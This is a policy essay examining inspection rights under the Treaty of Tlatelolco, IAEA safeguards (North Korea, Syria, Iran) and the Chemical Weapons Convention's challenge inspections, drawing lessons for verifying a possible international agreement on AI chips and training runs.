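The Christian Science Monitor's *UK press says Navy sent nuclear arms to Falklands* (1982) reported that, by November 1982, British newspapers were saying some ships had sailed with nuclear anti-submarine bombs. Hansard's *HL Deb 21 October 1991 vol 531 c107WA* records that ministers were still refusing to confirm or deny it in October 1991. The Ministry of Defence confirmed it on 5 December 2003, after a journalist asked under a code on open government.

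The ministry admitted that several ships had carried nuclear depth charges, bombs for destroying submarines. Seven containers had been lightly damaged when crews moved them from ship to ship. The ministry said the decision not to use the weapons was made before the ships left port, but unloading the weapons would have delayed the task force by 36 hours. It did not admit to breaking the treaty, and maintained that the weapons had never entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or of any South American country. It did not say how many weapons there were in total, and would not say whether HMS Sheffield had carried any. According to RTÉ's *Nuclear arms on Falkland ships*, the ministry explained that crews had moved the weapons between ships to keep them out of a Latin American zone.

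BBC News also reported in 2003 that the weapons had never reached the combat zone, because ships returning to Britain had taken them home. Files released later contradict this. In January 2022 the journalist Richard Norton-Taylor described one of them for Declassified UK, an investigative website. By the middle of May 1982 the aircraft carrier Hermes had 18 nuclear weapons on board, the carrier Invincible had 12 and the supply ship Regent had one. All three ships were inside the exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands. The Buenos Aires Times, summarising the same article, wrote that no ship had entered the zone, which appears to be a mistake. The ministry's claim could still be true, because the exclusion zone was far larger than the territorial waters.

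The number of live weapons remains uncertain. Some rounds were inert copies that the navy used to measure wear. According to a letter in *Falkland Islands* from Cooper, the ministry's top official, two of these were among the weapons on the same three ships. The total of 31 therefore probably includes a few that could not explode. The Ministry of Defence (2020) told a member of the public that it could not find a record of the total. Its published table of transfers gives the number of inert rounds, but only dates and places for the live ones.

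Those transfers would have made an inspection very difficult, because an inspector could have boarded the right ship a day after its weapons had left. The navy moved the weapons from frigates and destroyers to the carriers, where it could protect them better. According to the catalogue entry for the Ministry of Defence's *Deployment of Nuclear Weapons within the Falklands Task Group*, an inert round left HMS Sheffield on 16 April while HMS Coventry still had one. The defence secretary, John Nott, wrote "IMMEDIATELY" beside a note that the navy was considering removing it. Another Ministry of Defence minute describes a plan to take weapons off two supply ships so that the ships could join the landing.

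Britain may also have kept to its narrow reading of the treaty by moving the weapons. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, insisted that no ship carrying nuclear weapons should enter the three-mile territorial waters, according to the official history that Norton-Taylor cites. A ship at 15 knots crosses three nautical miles in 12 minutes. To confirm that every captain obeyed, an outsider would have had to follow the ships continuously or see the navy's logs.

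The Kingston meeting took place almost a year after the fighting ended, when searching the ships would have revealed little about where the weapons had been. The transfer records could have revealed much more. If an AI agreement covers movable objects such as chips, inspectors will need a right to see records of where those objects have been as well as a right to enter buildings.

### Two verdicts on OPANAL

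Héctor Gros Espiell, a Uruguayan diplomat, was OPANAL's General Secretary until 1981 and its special adviser during the war. He later wrote that in Resolution 170 the General Conference had probably done as much as it could to express its concern, and recalled that the United States and other NATO observers had passionately opposed any open condemnation of Britain. In a passage that Musto quotes, he conceded that there was no direct proof that British ships had carried nuclear weapons, but said he was personally convinced that they had.

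Serrano, a Mexican political scientist, was much harsher. She wrote that OPANAL had shown an "incapacity to take advantage of the legal and political opportunities" that the treaty gave it. But she also attributed the resolution's weakness to a lack of other legal instruments and probably to American pressure, an explanation close to Gros Espiell's defence.

Gros Espiell has the better case about inspection. OPANAL had no legal right to inspect British ships and no inspectors to send, and Britain would almost certainly have refused them. But Serrano's criticism does apply to how OPANAL used its other powers. Article 9 allowed the Council to call a special session of the General Conference when it thought circumstances required one, and a war in the region with a nuclear-armed state surely qualified. A session in May 1982 could have put formal questions to Britain while the weapons were still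 at sea. Even without a session, the secretariat could have written in its April memorandum that it did not know whether the ships were carrying nuclear weapons.

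## The IAEA's special inspections: North Korea refused, Syria was never asked

Since the 1992 amendment, the Treaty of Tlatelolco's inspection right has been only as strong as the IAEA's own power of special inspection. The IAEA is publicly known to have used that power twice, in Romania, which invited inspectors in 1992, and in North Korea, which refused them in 1993. It never requested a special inspection in Syria, where Israel bombed a secret reactor in 2007.

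### What the model agreement allows

The IAEA's power to make special inspections comes from its template for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Routine inspections under it are limited to the accounts and certain "strategic points" in declared plants, which the state and the IAEA have agreed on beforehand. A special inspection adds to the agreed amount of routine inspection or takes inspectors to other places and records.

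Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection in two cases. In the first, the state itself warns in a special report that it may have lost nuclear material or that somebody could have removed some. In the second, the IAEA judges that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities".

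That second trigger is broad, because the IAEA only has to show that it lacks the information to do its job, not that a state has cheated. Other governments can pass on intelligence but cannot demand an inspection, whereas any party could under the original Tlatelolco text. In practice, the Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff, decides whether to ask for one.

Under paragraph 77, the state and the IAEA must then "consult forthwith". The IAEA may go to additional places, but only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, and either side can ask for binding arbitration. Even if arbitration has begun, paragraph 18 lets the Board decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.

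The Board cannot force entry either. Its strongest provision is paragraph 19, which lets it find that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. It can then report the state to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it, but it does not need proof that any material is missing, so a state can't avoid the finding by withholding evidence.

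The template sets no time limit for the consultations, so a special inspection can give a state more warning than a routine one. Notice for routine inspections is between 24 hours and a week, and the IAEA may carry out some of them without notice. During the consultations before a special inspection, the state also learns where the inspectors want to look.

The IAEA paid little attention to undeclared sites until 1991, when inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections, but added that they should be rare. At the same meeting it approved Syria's safeguards agreement (Simpson 2008, *IAEA special inspections after Israel’s raid on Syria*). The Board also decided that states should report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. The old rule had only required them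 to submit the design as early as possible before nuclear material arrived, so a state could argue that it did not yet have to declare an unfinished reactor. A register of data centres would need a similar rule to cover a building before its chips arrive.

Romania provided the first case a few months later. Its new government wanted to show that it had abandoned the nuclear weapons programme of Nicolae Ceausescu, the dictator overthrown in 1989, and asked the IAEA to examine unreported plutonium experiments. Romania made the request in May 1992, and the Director General reported the results in September (Heinonen 2010, *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*). Because nobody resisted, the case is weak evidence of how the power works against a reluctant state.

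### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, nearly five years late. Its first declaration, on 4 May, listed a "Radiochemical Laboratory" at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. This was an unfinished plant for reprocessing, the separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Officials said they had run it once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small reactor. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from a history of the agency, they showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium.

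Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the reprocessing waste. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match, but the samples did not. Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the mismatch indicated both plutonium that North Korea had not declared and waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

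Blix also explained why the inspectors looked for waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but producing one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs a purpose-built store. Similarly, the model from a hidden training run fits on a few hard drives, but the chips and power supply that produced it fill a building.

American satellite images showed two possible waste stores at Yongbyon. Two IAEA officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, pictures from autumn 1992 showed the North Koreans covering a waste store with earth. They had also erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

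### From a polite request to a finding

Blix first tried to see the two sites without a special inspection. At talks in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, he asked to visit them under a standing invitation from North Korea's atomic energy minister to see any site, declared or not. He thought this would be easier for North Korea to accept. The minister did not refuse, but said it would not be "normal" to take samples on such a visit. In January a senior mission went to Pyongyang, and an inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in discussions, but neither reached the sites.

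According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA answered that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant, and that it could not ignore the American images when its own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration. This was a strong answer, because North Korea could more easily have presented the inspection as American spying if the case had rested on the images alone.

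The formal procedure then moved quickly:

| Date in 1993 | Days since the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 0 | Blix requests access to the two sites and to further records |
| 25 February | 16 | The Board backs him and calls access "essential and urgent" |
| 12 March | 31 | North Korea announces that it will withdraw from the NPT |
| 1 April | 51 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council |
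| 11 May | 91 | The Security Council calls on North Korea to comply |

At its February meeting, the Board viewed the satellite pictures in closed session and supported Blix without a vote. On 10 March, North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors because of a joint American and South Korean military exercise and a "state of semi war". Blix answered that neither this situation nor North Korea's later notice of withdrawal from the NPT suspended the safeguards agreement, since withdrawal takes three months. He also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets if inspectors could still take samples. On 30 March, North Korea said it was ready to consult about safeguards, but not about special inspections.

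On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was breaking its agreement by denying access and that the IAEA could not verify what had happened to the country's nuclear material. It made no finding on whether North Korea had built a bomb or how much plutonium it had hidden.

Fifty-one days was fast for a committee of governments, but it would have been too slow to catch many training runs in progress. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Blix had also spent ten weeks on informal requests before the 51 days began.

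### What became of the two sites

The Security Council's resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but it imposed no penalty. On 11 June 1993, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but continued to reject the special inspection. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records that in August North Korea said it would let inspectors in only to change the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. The inspectors left after completing part of the work they had planned.

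The IAEA also wanted to examine the fuel rods from North Korea's small reactor as they were removed, to check North Korea's claim that they were the original load. An earlier load could have supplied the missing plutonium. In May 1994 the operators unloaded the rods so hastily that the inspectors could no longer reconstruct the core's history.

In June the Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war. Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and his visit led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. The deal postponed full compliance, including access to the two suspected sites, until much of the reactor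 project was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years.

The inspection never took place. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the deal collapsed. By the end of December North Korea had cut the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. It announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors later returned to monitor a shutdown at Yongbyon, but had to leave again in April 2009, according to an IAEA chronology. The agency has never been able to verify the declaration of May 1992.

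### One visit to a cleared site in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The Syrian government cleared the ruins and built over them. In April 2008 American officials published evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria allowed IAEA inspectors to visit in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria then refused their requests to return and to see three other places that intelligence and purchasing records had linked to nuclear work.

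These were requests for voluntary cooperation. In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009) argued that the IAEA should make them binding. If Syria refused, the Board could find it in non-compliance because the agency could not verify its nuclear material, without having to prove that the building was a reactor. To avoid another Korean crisis, they proposed that the Board report Syria to the Security Council for information only, and that Council members promise not to impose sanctions if Syria cooperated, even if the building turned out to have been a reactor.

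Heinonen, like Goldschmidt a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, made the same case in November 2010. He thought people had misread the Board's wish that special inspections be rare. In his view, the need seldom arises because most states cooperate, but the IAEA should use the power when it does. South Korea and Libya had also failed to report nuclear work, and he said the IAEA could have invoked special inspections there. It did not need to, because both governments gave it all the access it asked for. Gregory Schulte, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, preferred diplomacy backed by the prospect of a special inspection.

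The US government also urged Yukiya Amano, who had become Director General in December 2009, to request one. He did not.

### Why the IAEA held back

According to Acton and colleagues, North Korea's reaction in 1993 had left the IAEA hesitant to request another special inspection. Simpson predicted in February 2008 that it would not request one in Syria. An inspection that found nothing would have damaged the agency's credibility, and a request that the Board rejected would have damaged it more. Under paragraph 77, Syria could have taken the dispute to the Board, where many governments distrusted intelligence supplied by other states.

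The agency also risked losing funding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, a dispute over how to punish Israel led the United States to suspend its participation in the IAEA, and its funding, for five months. Blix reportedly warned at the time that a longer suspension could cripple the agency's work.

A special inspection also raised a legal difficulty, because safeguards apply to nuclear material and an unfinished reactor may not contain any. Simpson thought the words "if the Agency considers" in paragraph 73 allowed the IAEA to act anyway, since an undeclared reactor would cast doubt on the rest of a state's declarations. Her other main objection, that the accusation rested on press reports and ambiguous photographs, became much weaker after the American disclosures and the uranium samples, but the political risks remained.

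Amano's predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, gave a reason of principle in November 2008, saying that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and colleagues replied that an accused person cannot stop a police investigation, whereas a state can prevent proof by keeping inspectors out. The agreement supports their view, since the test in paragraph 19 is whether the IAEA can verify a state's material, not whether anyone has proved its guilt. But a Director General who takes ElBaradei's view can decline to ask for a special inspection.

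### A finding without an inspection

Amano instead checked the American intelligence against publicly available evidence and concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reported that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers had added the qualification. On 9 June 2011 the Board voted nearly three to one to find Syria in non-compliance.

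Many governments abstained, some because they thought "very likely" too weak a basis and others because they did not trust the IAEA's judgement. Russia and China voted against, and since both have a veto in the Security Council, Hibbs expected no action there. The Board had shown it could reach a finding without carrying out a special inspection or even being refused one. But the finding came almost four years after the bombing, and inspectors still had not seen where Syria kept the reactor's fuel.

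### What inspectors found after Assad

The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In June 2025 the new authorities let the IAEA take more samples at a place where it had found particles of processed uranium the year before. Syria itself revealed the larger discovery on 17 July 2026, when it wrote to the agency to declare a site that Assad's government had kept secret, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*. Rafael Grossi, the present Director General, visited the site with inspectors on 18 August. They took samples that morning, Syria's foreign minister said at a press conference reported in Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet's (2026) *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*.

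The site held 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal, according to Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). Syria's reactor resembled North Korea's small one at Yongbyon, which takes about 50 tonnes. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA established that Assad's government had concealed a reactor under construction, a plant to make its fuel and a fuel store. The Board voted unanimously on 9 September to end the investigation, according to Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

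The Board's 2011 finding was therefore correct, but confirmation came 19 years after the bombing and depended on a change of government. Even if Assad had agreed to a special inspection in 2009, inspectors might not have found the uranium. The IAEA can only ask to see places it has reason to suspect, and press accounts describe the fuel store as a site Syria had never disclosed.

### Complementary access

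The cases of Iraq and North Korea convinced the IAEA's members that inspectors had to look for undeclared nuclear work as well as check declarations. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires those states to declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also gives inspectors a right called complementary access, which they can use to settle a question about a declaration or an inconsistency in it.

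The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of such a visit, but two hours can be enough if inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can also ask to take environmental samples, such as swabs that pick up traces of uranium, at a place the state has never declared. If the state cannot admit them there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means. The state can also ask for managed access to protect its secrets.

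Complementary access is part of the IAEA's ordinary work and needs no decision by the Board, so asking for it is much less of an accusation than asking for a special inspection. But it is available only in states that have accepted the protocol. Simpson counted 86 in January 2008, and there are now more than 140, but North Korea and Assad's Syria never accepted it.

Short notice also does little if the state refuses. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for complementary access to two undeclared places in Iran, which was then applying the protocol provisionally. Iran kept the inspectors out for about seven months, until after the Board had passed a resolution and Grossi had travelled to Tehran. The samples the inspectors took contained uranium particles.

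### The Iran deal's 24-day limit

The nuclear deal that Iran made in 2015 with six powers and the European Union set a deadline for disputes of this kind. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared place and Iran objected, the procedure was:

1. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days from the request to agree on access or on some other way to settle the question.
2. If they failed, a Joint Commission had up to seven days to consult and advise on what Iran should do.
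3. Iran had three more days to carry this out.

The commission's eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. No single government had a veto, unlike in the Security Council, where five governments do. But the United States left the deal in May 2018, after which the four remaining Western members would have needed Russia or China to reach five votes. The 2020 dispute went through the IAEA's own Board, and the 24-day procedure remained untested.

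Critics complained that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Defenders answered that traces of uranium are very hard to remove, and evidence from Dair Alzour supports this. Inspectors found particles there nine months after the bombing, on ground that Syria had cleared. This defence does not apply to AI, because computation leaves no residue in the soil, and 24 days would be long enough to finish many training runs or move a good number of chips.

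The deadline no longer has practical force. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany began the process that restored UN sanctions a month later, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

By then Iran had also shut inspectors out of its most important plants. The IAEA has had no access to them since Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. In June, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that inspectors' visits were a central part of an interim agreement to end it. But at a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi was still urging Iran to grant access.

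Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, gives Iran's explanation that normal inspections under continuous attack were "irrational" and "materially impracticable". The Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the day it closed the Syrian case, according to Ajeeb's *الطاقة الذرية" تحيل إيران إلى مجلس الأمن على خلفية برنامجها النووي* (2026). North Korea had cited a "state of semi war" in 1993, but nobody had bombed Yongbyon. Iran has stronger grounds for its claim, which makes its refusal harder to interpret.

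### How much a refusal proves

Special inspections can easily be judged a failure. The IAEA has demanded one against a state's wishes only once, in North Korea, and it never saw the two sites. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, and the agency was then too cautious to request a special inspection in Syria. Fischer called the procedure "very confrontational" and was even more troubled by the Security Council's reluctance to act on North Korea's violation.

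But he also thought that North Korea's refusal had deepened suspicion of its programme. The request turned a technical argument about isotopes into a simple question of whether North Korea would open two sites. Its refusal gave the Board grounds for a formal finding within 51 days. Acton and colleagues wanted to use a request to Syria in the same way.

A refusal is good evidence only if an innocent state would probably have said yes. In terms of odds:

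odds of cheating after a refusal = odds before × (chance that a cheat refuses ÷ chance that an innocent state refuses)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse an inspection nine times in ten. If an innocent state would refuse only one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. If an innocent state would refuse six times in ten, the probability rises only to 60%.

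The mismatched samples had already made it much more likely than not that North Korea was hiding a violation. Its claim that the sites were military gave it a possible innocent reason to refuse, but Blix weakened that excuse when he offered to protect military secrets. Managed access therefore makes a refusal more incriminating, as well as making inspections easier to accept. This matters particularly for data centres, because a government that is complying with an AI agreement might still want to protect a company's trade secrets or unrelated military work.

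The argument for treating refusal as evidence is convincing up to the Board's finding in April 1993. After that, North Korea kept its secrets, accepted the consequences, and was even promised two reactors. Paragraph 19 had let the Board draw a conclusion from the refusal, but the agreement set no deadline for admitting inspectors, and any serious penalty depended on the Security Council. An AI agreement could set both the deadline and the penalty in advance, for example by stopping sales of AI chips to any state that had not admitted inspectors by a fixed date.

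## The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, a strong right left unused

Any of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can have a site in another party's territory inspected, even one the host government never declared. The host has no right to refuse, and only a very large majority of other governments can stop the inspection. No government has publicly requested one in the 29 years since the convention took effect.

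The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. A Director-General runs the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors, and 41 governments sit on its Executive Council. Inspectors made about 6,600 routine inspections between 1997 and 2017, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a student article in a law journal. Many of these inspections were at commercial plants with ordinary products and trade secrets, so the convention is a closer precedent for AI than the nuclear treaties are.

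### A ban on purposes as well as substances

Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. The convention deals with such chemicals by defining a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement.

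The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine much of what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no use outside war, is on Schedule 1. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force intends to drop it on people. The convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. In its *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, the UK government accused Russia of using tear gas this way in Ukraine.

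This definition stops a government from escaping the ban by inventing a new poison. Its weakness is that it depends on intention, which inspectors cannot see. They can measure quantities, however, and a waterworks with a hundred times the chlorine it needs would be suspicious. An AI agreement could similarly test whether the number of chips at a site fits the owner's stated business. That test would be weaker, because a company that runs AI models for millions of customers has a good reason to own many chips.

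### The request and the vote to stop it

Article IX grants the right to request a challenge inspection, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reprints it under the title *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable.

The requesting party sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must give:

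- the state to be inspected
- the point of entry, usually an international airport
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, with "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer it wants to send with the inspectors.

The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it is complete. The requesting party can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspected party must receive it, 12 hours before the inspectors land. The inspected party may therefore have only 12 hours' warning, although a government with allies on the Council could hear of the request sooner. The requesting party should give the site's coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is about 31 metres from north to south.

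The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. The requesting and inspected parties cannot take part, so if both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, and nine abstentions are enough for it to go ahead.

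Preparations for a challenge inspection continue while the Executive Council deliberates, so delay helps the requesting party. Tlatelolco's 1992 text gives that advantage to the suspected party, because a request doesn't go to the IAEA until OPANAL's Council agrees to send it.

China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every other procedure before requesting a challenge inspection, while the European Union considers consultation optional. The EU has the better argument, because Article IX encourages consultation "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection, and Greengarden notes that the negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort".

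### Five days from notice to access

Part X sets a latest time for each step. If the host uses every hour it has, an inspection of an undeclared site runs like this:

| Hours after the inspectors land | Step |
|---|---|
| −12 | The inspected party receives the request and the location |
| 0 | The inspectors arrive and present their mandate |
| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
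| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The host must give access |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

The last figure is the latest time for access plus the maximum inspection period of 84 hours. The host can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after it receives notice, and they then have three and a half days inside.

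Most of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. The requesting party's version must run at least ten metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences. The host can propose an alternative, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site.

Greengarden expected that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter. Part X does not allow this, because the alternative perimeter must include the whole requested area and should stay close to it. A host could still gain from proposing a wider perimeter, which would keep inspectors further from the suspect building during the talks. By hour 108, the host must give access inside the originally requested perimeter, whichever perimeter becomes final.

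Exit monitoring is meant to keep evidence from being removed during the talks. Inspectors may photograph traffic, search departing vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples in a 50-metre-wide band around the perimeter. They may not search people or personal cars leaving the site.

The procedure is weakest before the host starts recording exits, which can be a full day after it receives notice, enough time to load trucks. At an AI site, a person could also walk out with a model on a hard drive after recording starts, although removing thousands of chips would take more than a few private cars.

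Five days is shorter than the 24 allowed under the 2015 Iran deal, and the IAEA's special inspections have no deadline. Large training runs last weeks or months, so inspectors could arrive while one was still running. But the operators would have plenty of time to stop it and delete its files.

Access to declared sites is faster. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before they enter a declared industrial plant can last no more than three hours. Declaring a site settles much of the argument about its boundaries in advance, and a register of data centres could do the same.

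### What the host may cover up

Managed access lets the host protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it can take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and can take measures to protect national security. According to Part X, these measures may include:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering displays, stores and equipment
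- covering computers and other electronic systems
- logging off computers and switching off data displays
- limiting the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products
- having inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within them, instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

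If the host keeps inspectors from fully examining something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the item is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from a doorway. The host may not use managed access to conceal a violation. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive method that could answer the question and collect only relevant facts.

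Limiting the number of buildings can greatly reduce the chance of finding anything. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and inspectors pick five at random. If the evidence is all in one building, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If it is spread over three, the chance of choosing at least one of them is:

1 − C(17,5) ÷ C(20,5) = 1 − 6,188 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 60%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k buildings from n. A cheat therefore does better by keeping everything in one place. Since the inspectors make the choice, good intelligence can improve these odds considerably.

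The limit on samples has a more serious flaw, which is that an analysis restricted to scheduled chemicals would miss chlorine, because chlorine is not scheduled. The host would still have to answer a suspicion about chlorine in some other way. Two of the other measures hide computers, which are what inspectors would come to a data centre to examine.

### The report and the penalty for abuse

The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask for confidential information to be removed. The final version is due within 30 days and goes to every party. It must assess how much access the host gave, so obstruction is recorded even if the inspectors find nothing.

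The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the requesting party abused its right. It can recommend action to the conference of all the parties, which can suspend a violator's rights. If the Council finds abuse, it considers whether the requesting party should pay some of the cost. Article IX has no other specific penalty for an abusive request. By contrast, Tlatelolco's 1967 text normally made the requesting party pay even if it had acted in good faith. Expense is therefore unlikely to be why nobody has used the convention's right.

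### No requests since 1997

In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025), the Director-General wrote that no party had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force. Nor had any party requested the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use. Unlike the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat cannot act on its own. The Director-General told the Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" under the convention (OPCW, 2025).

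Accounts of the dispute over Sudan in November 2026 mention requests for clarification but no challenge inspection, so probably no state has yet used the right. By contrast, armies have inspected one another many times under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

Specialists have offered several explanations for why governments have not used this right, many of which Greengarden collects. A government that requests an inspection may face one in return, and may have to reveal how it learned of a site. An inspection that finds nothing could make a guilty state look innocent. Governments also have other procedures that cause less offence. Syria and Sudan are good tests of these explanations, because in both cases other governments publicly accused a party to the convention of using chemical weapons.

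### Syria, where governments bombed instead

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared. Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, without first requesting a challenge inspection of any of them.

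The three governments were willing to bomb Syria, so fear of retaliation does not explain this well. They may still have wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of their own defence laboratories. Greengarden suggested that several states could make a joint request to spread the risk, and expected the Council to stop a spiteful request from Syria. The Council might have failed, because Syria's friends could have protected its request with only about a quarter of the seats.

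The need to protect intelligence is a stronger explanation in other cases. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but did not request an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, suspected that the United States did not want to reveal its sources. Greengarden argued against this explanation for Syria by pointing to thousands of public videos of attacks, but a video of an attack does not show where the weapons came from. The bombing is better evidence against it, because the three governments' choice of targets revealed which sites they suspected, though not how they had identified them.

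The fear of a clean result fits Syria best. The OPCW was already inspecting Barzah under a special decision of its Council. In January 2017 Syria received ten days' notice of the first visit but postponed it, so the inspectors arrived more than five weeks after the original notice. They did not see every area. After a later visit, in November 2017, the Director-General reported that the samples contained no scheduled chemicals and that the inspectors had seen no violations of the convention. A search limited to scheduled chemicals would not have revealed chlorine.

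A challenge inspection would have been much faster, but it might have found nothing either. American officials believed Assad's chemicals were scattered far beyond the three targets, with some in schools and apartment buildings. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if inspectors found nothing, Assad's ally Russia would use the result to discredit the OPCW. The convention allows repeated requests, so one clean result need not settle the matter, but each new request would be harder to defend.

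After Assad fell, the new government declared more chemicals, which showed that there had been some to find. In July 2026 the Council approved plans to destroy some of them, including materials for making a nerve agent. AP reported that it also restored Syria's voting rights. As with the uranium at Deir el-Zour, more was revealed after the government changed than inspectors had been able to uncover.

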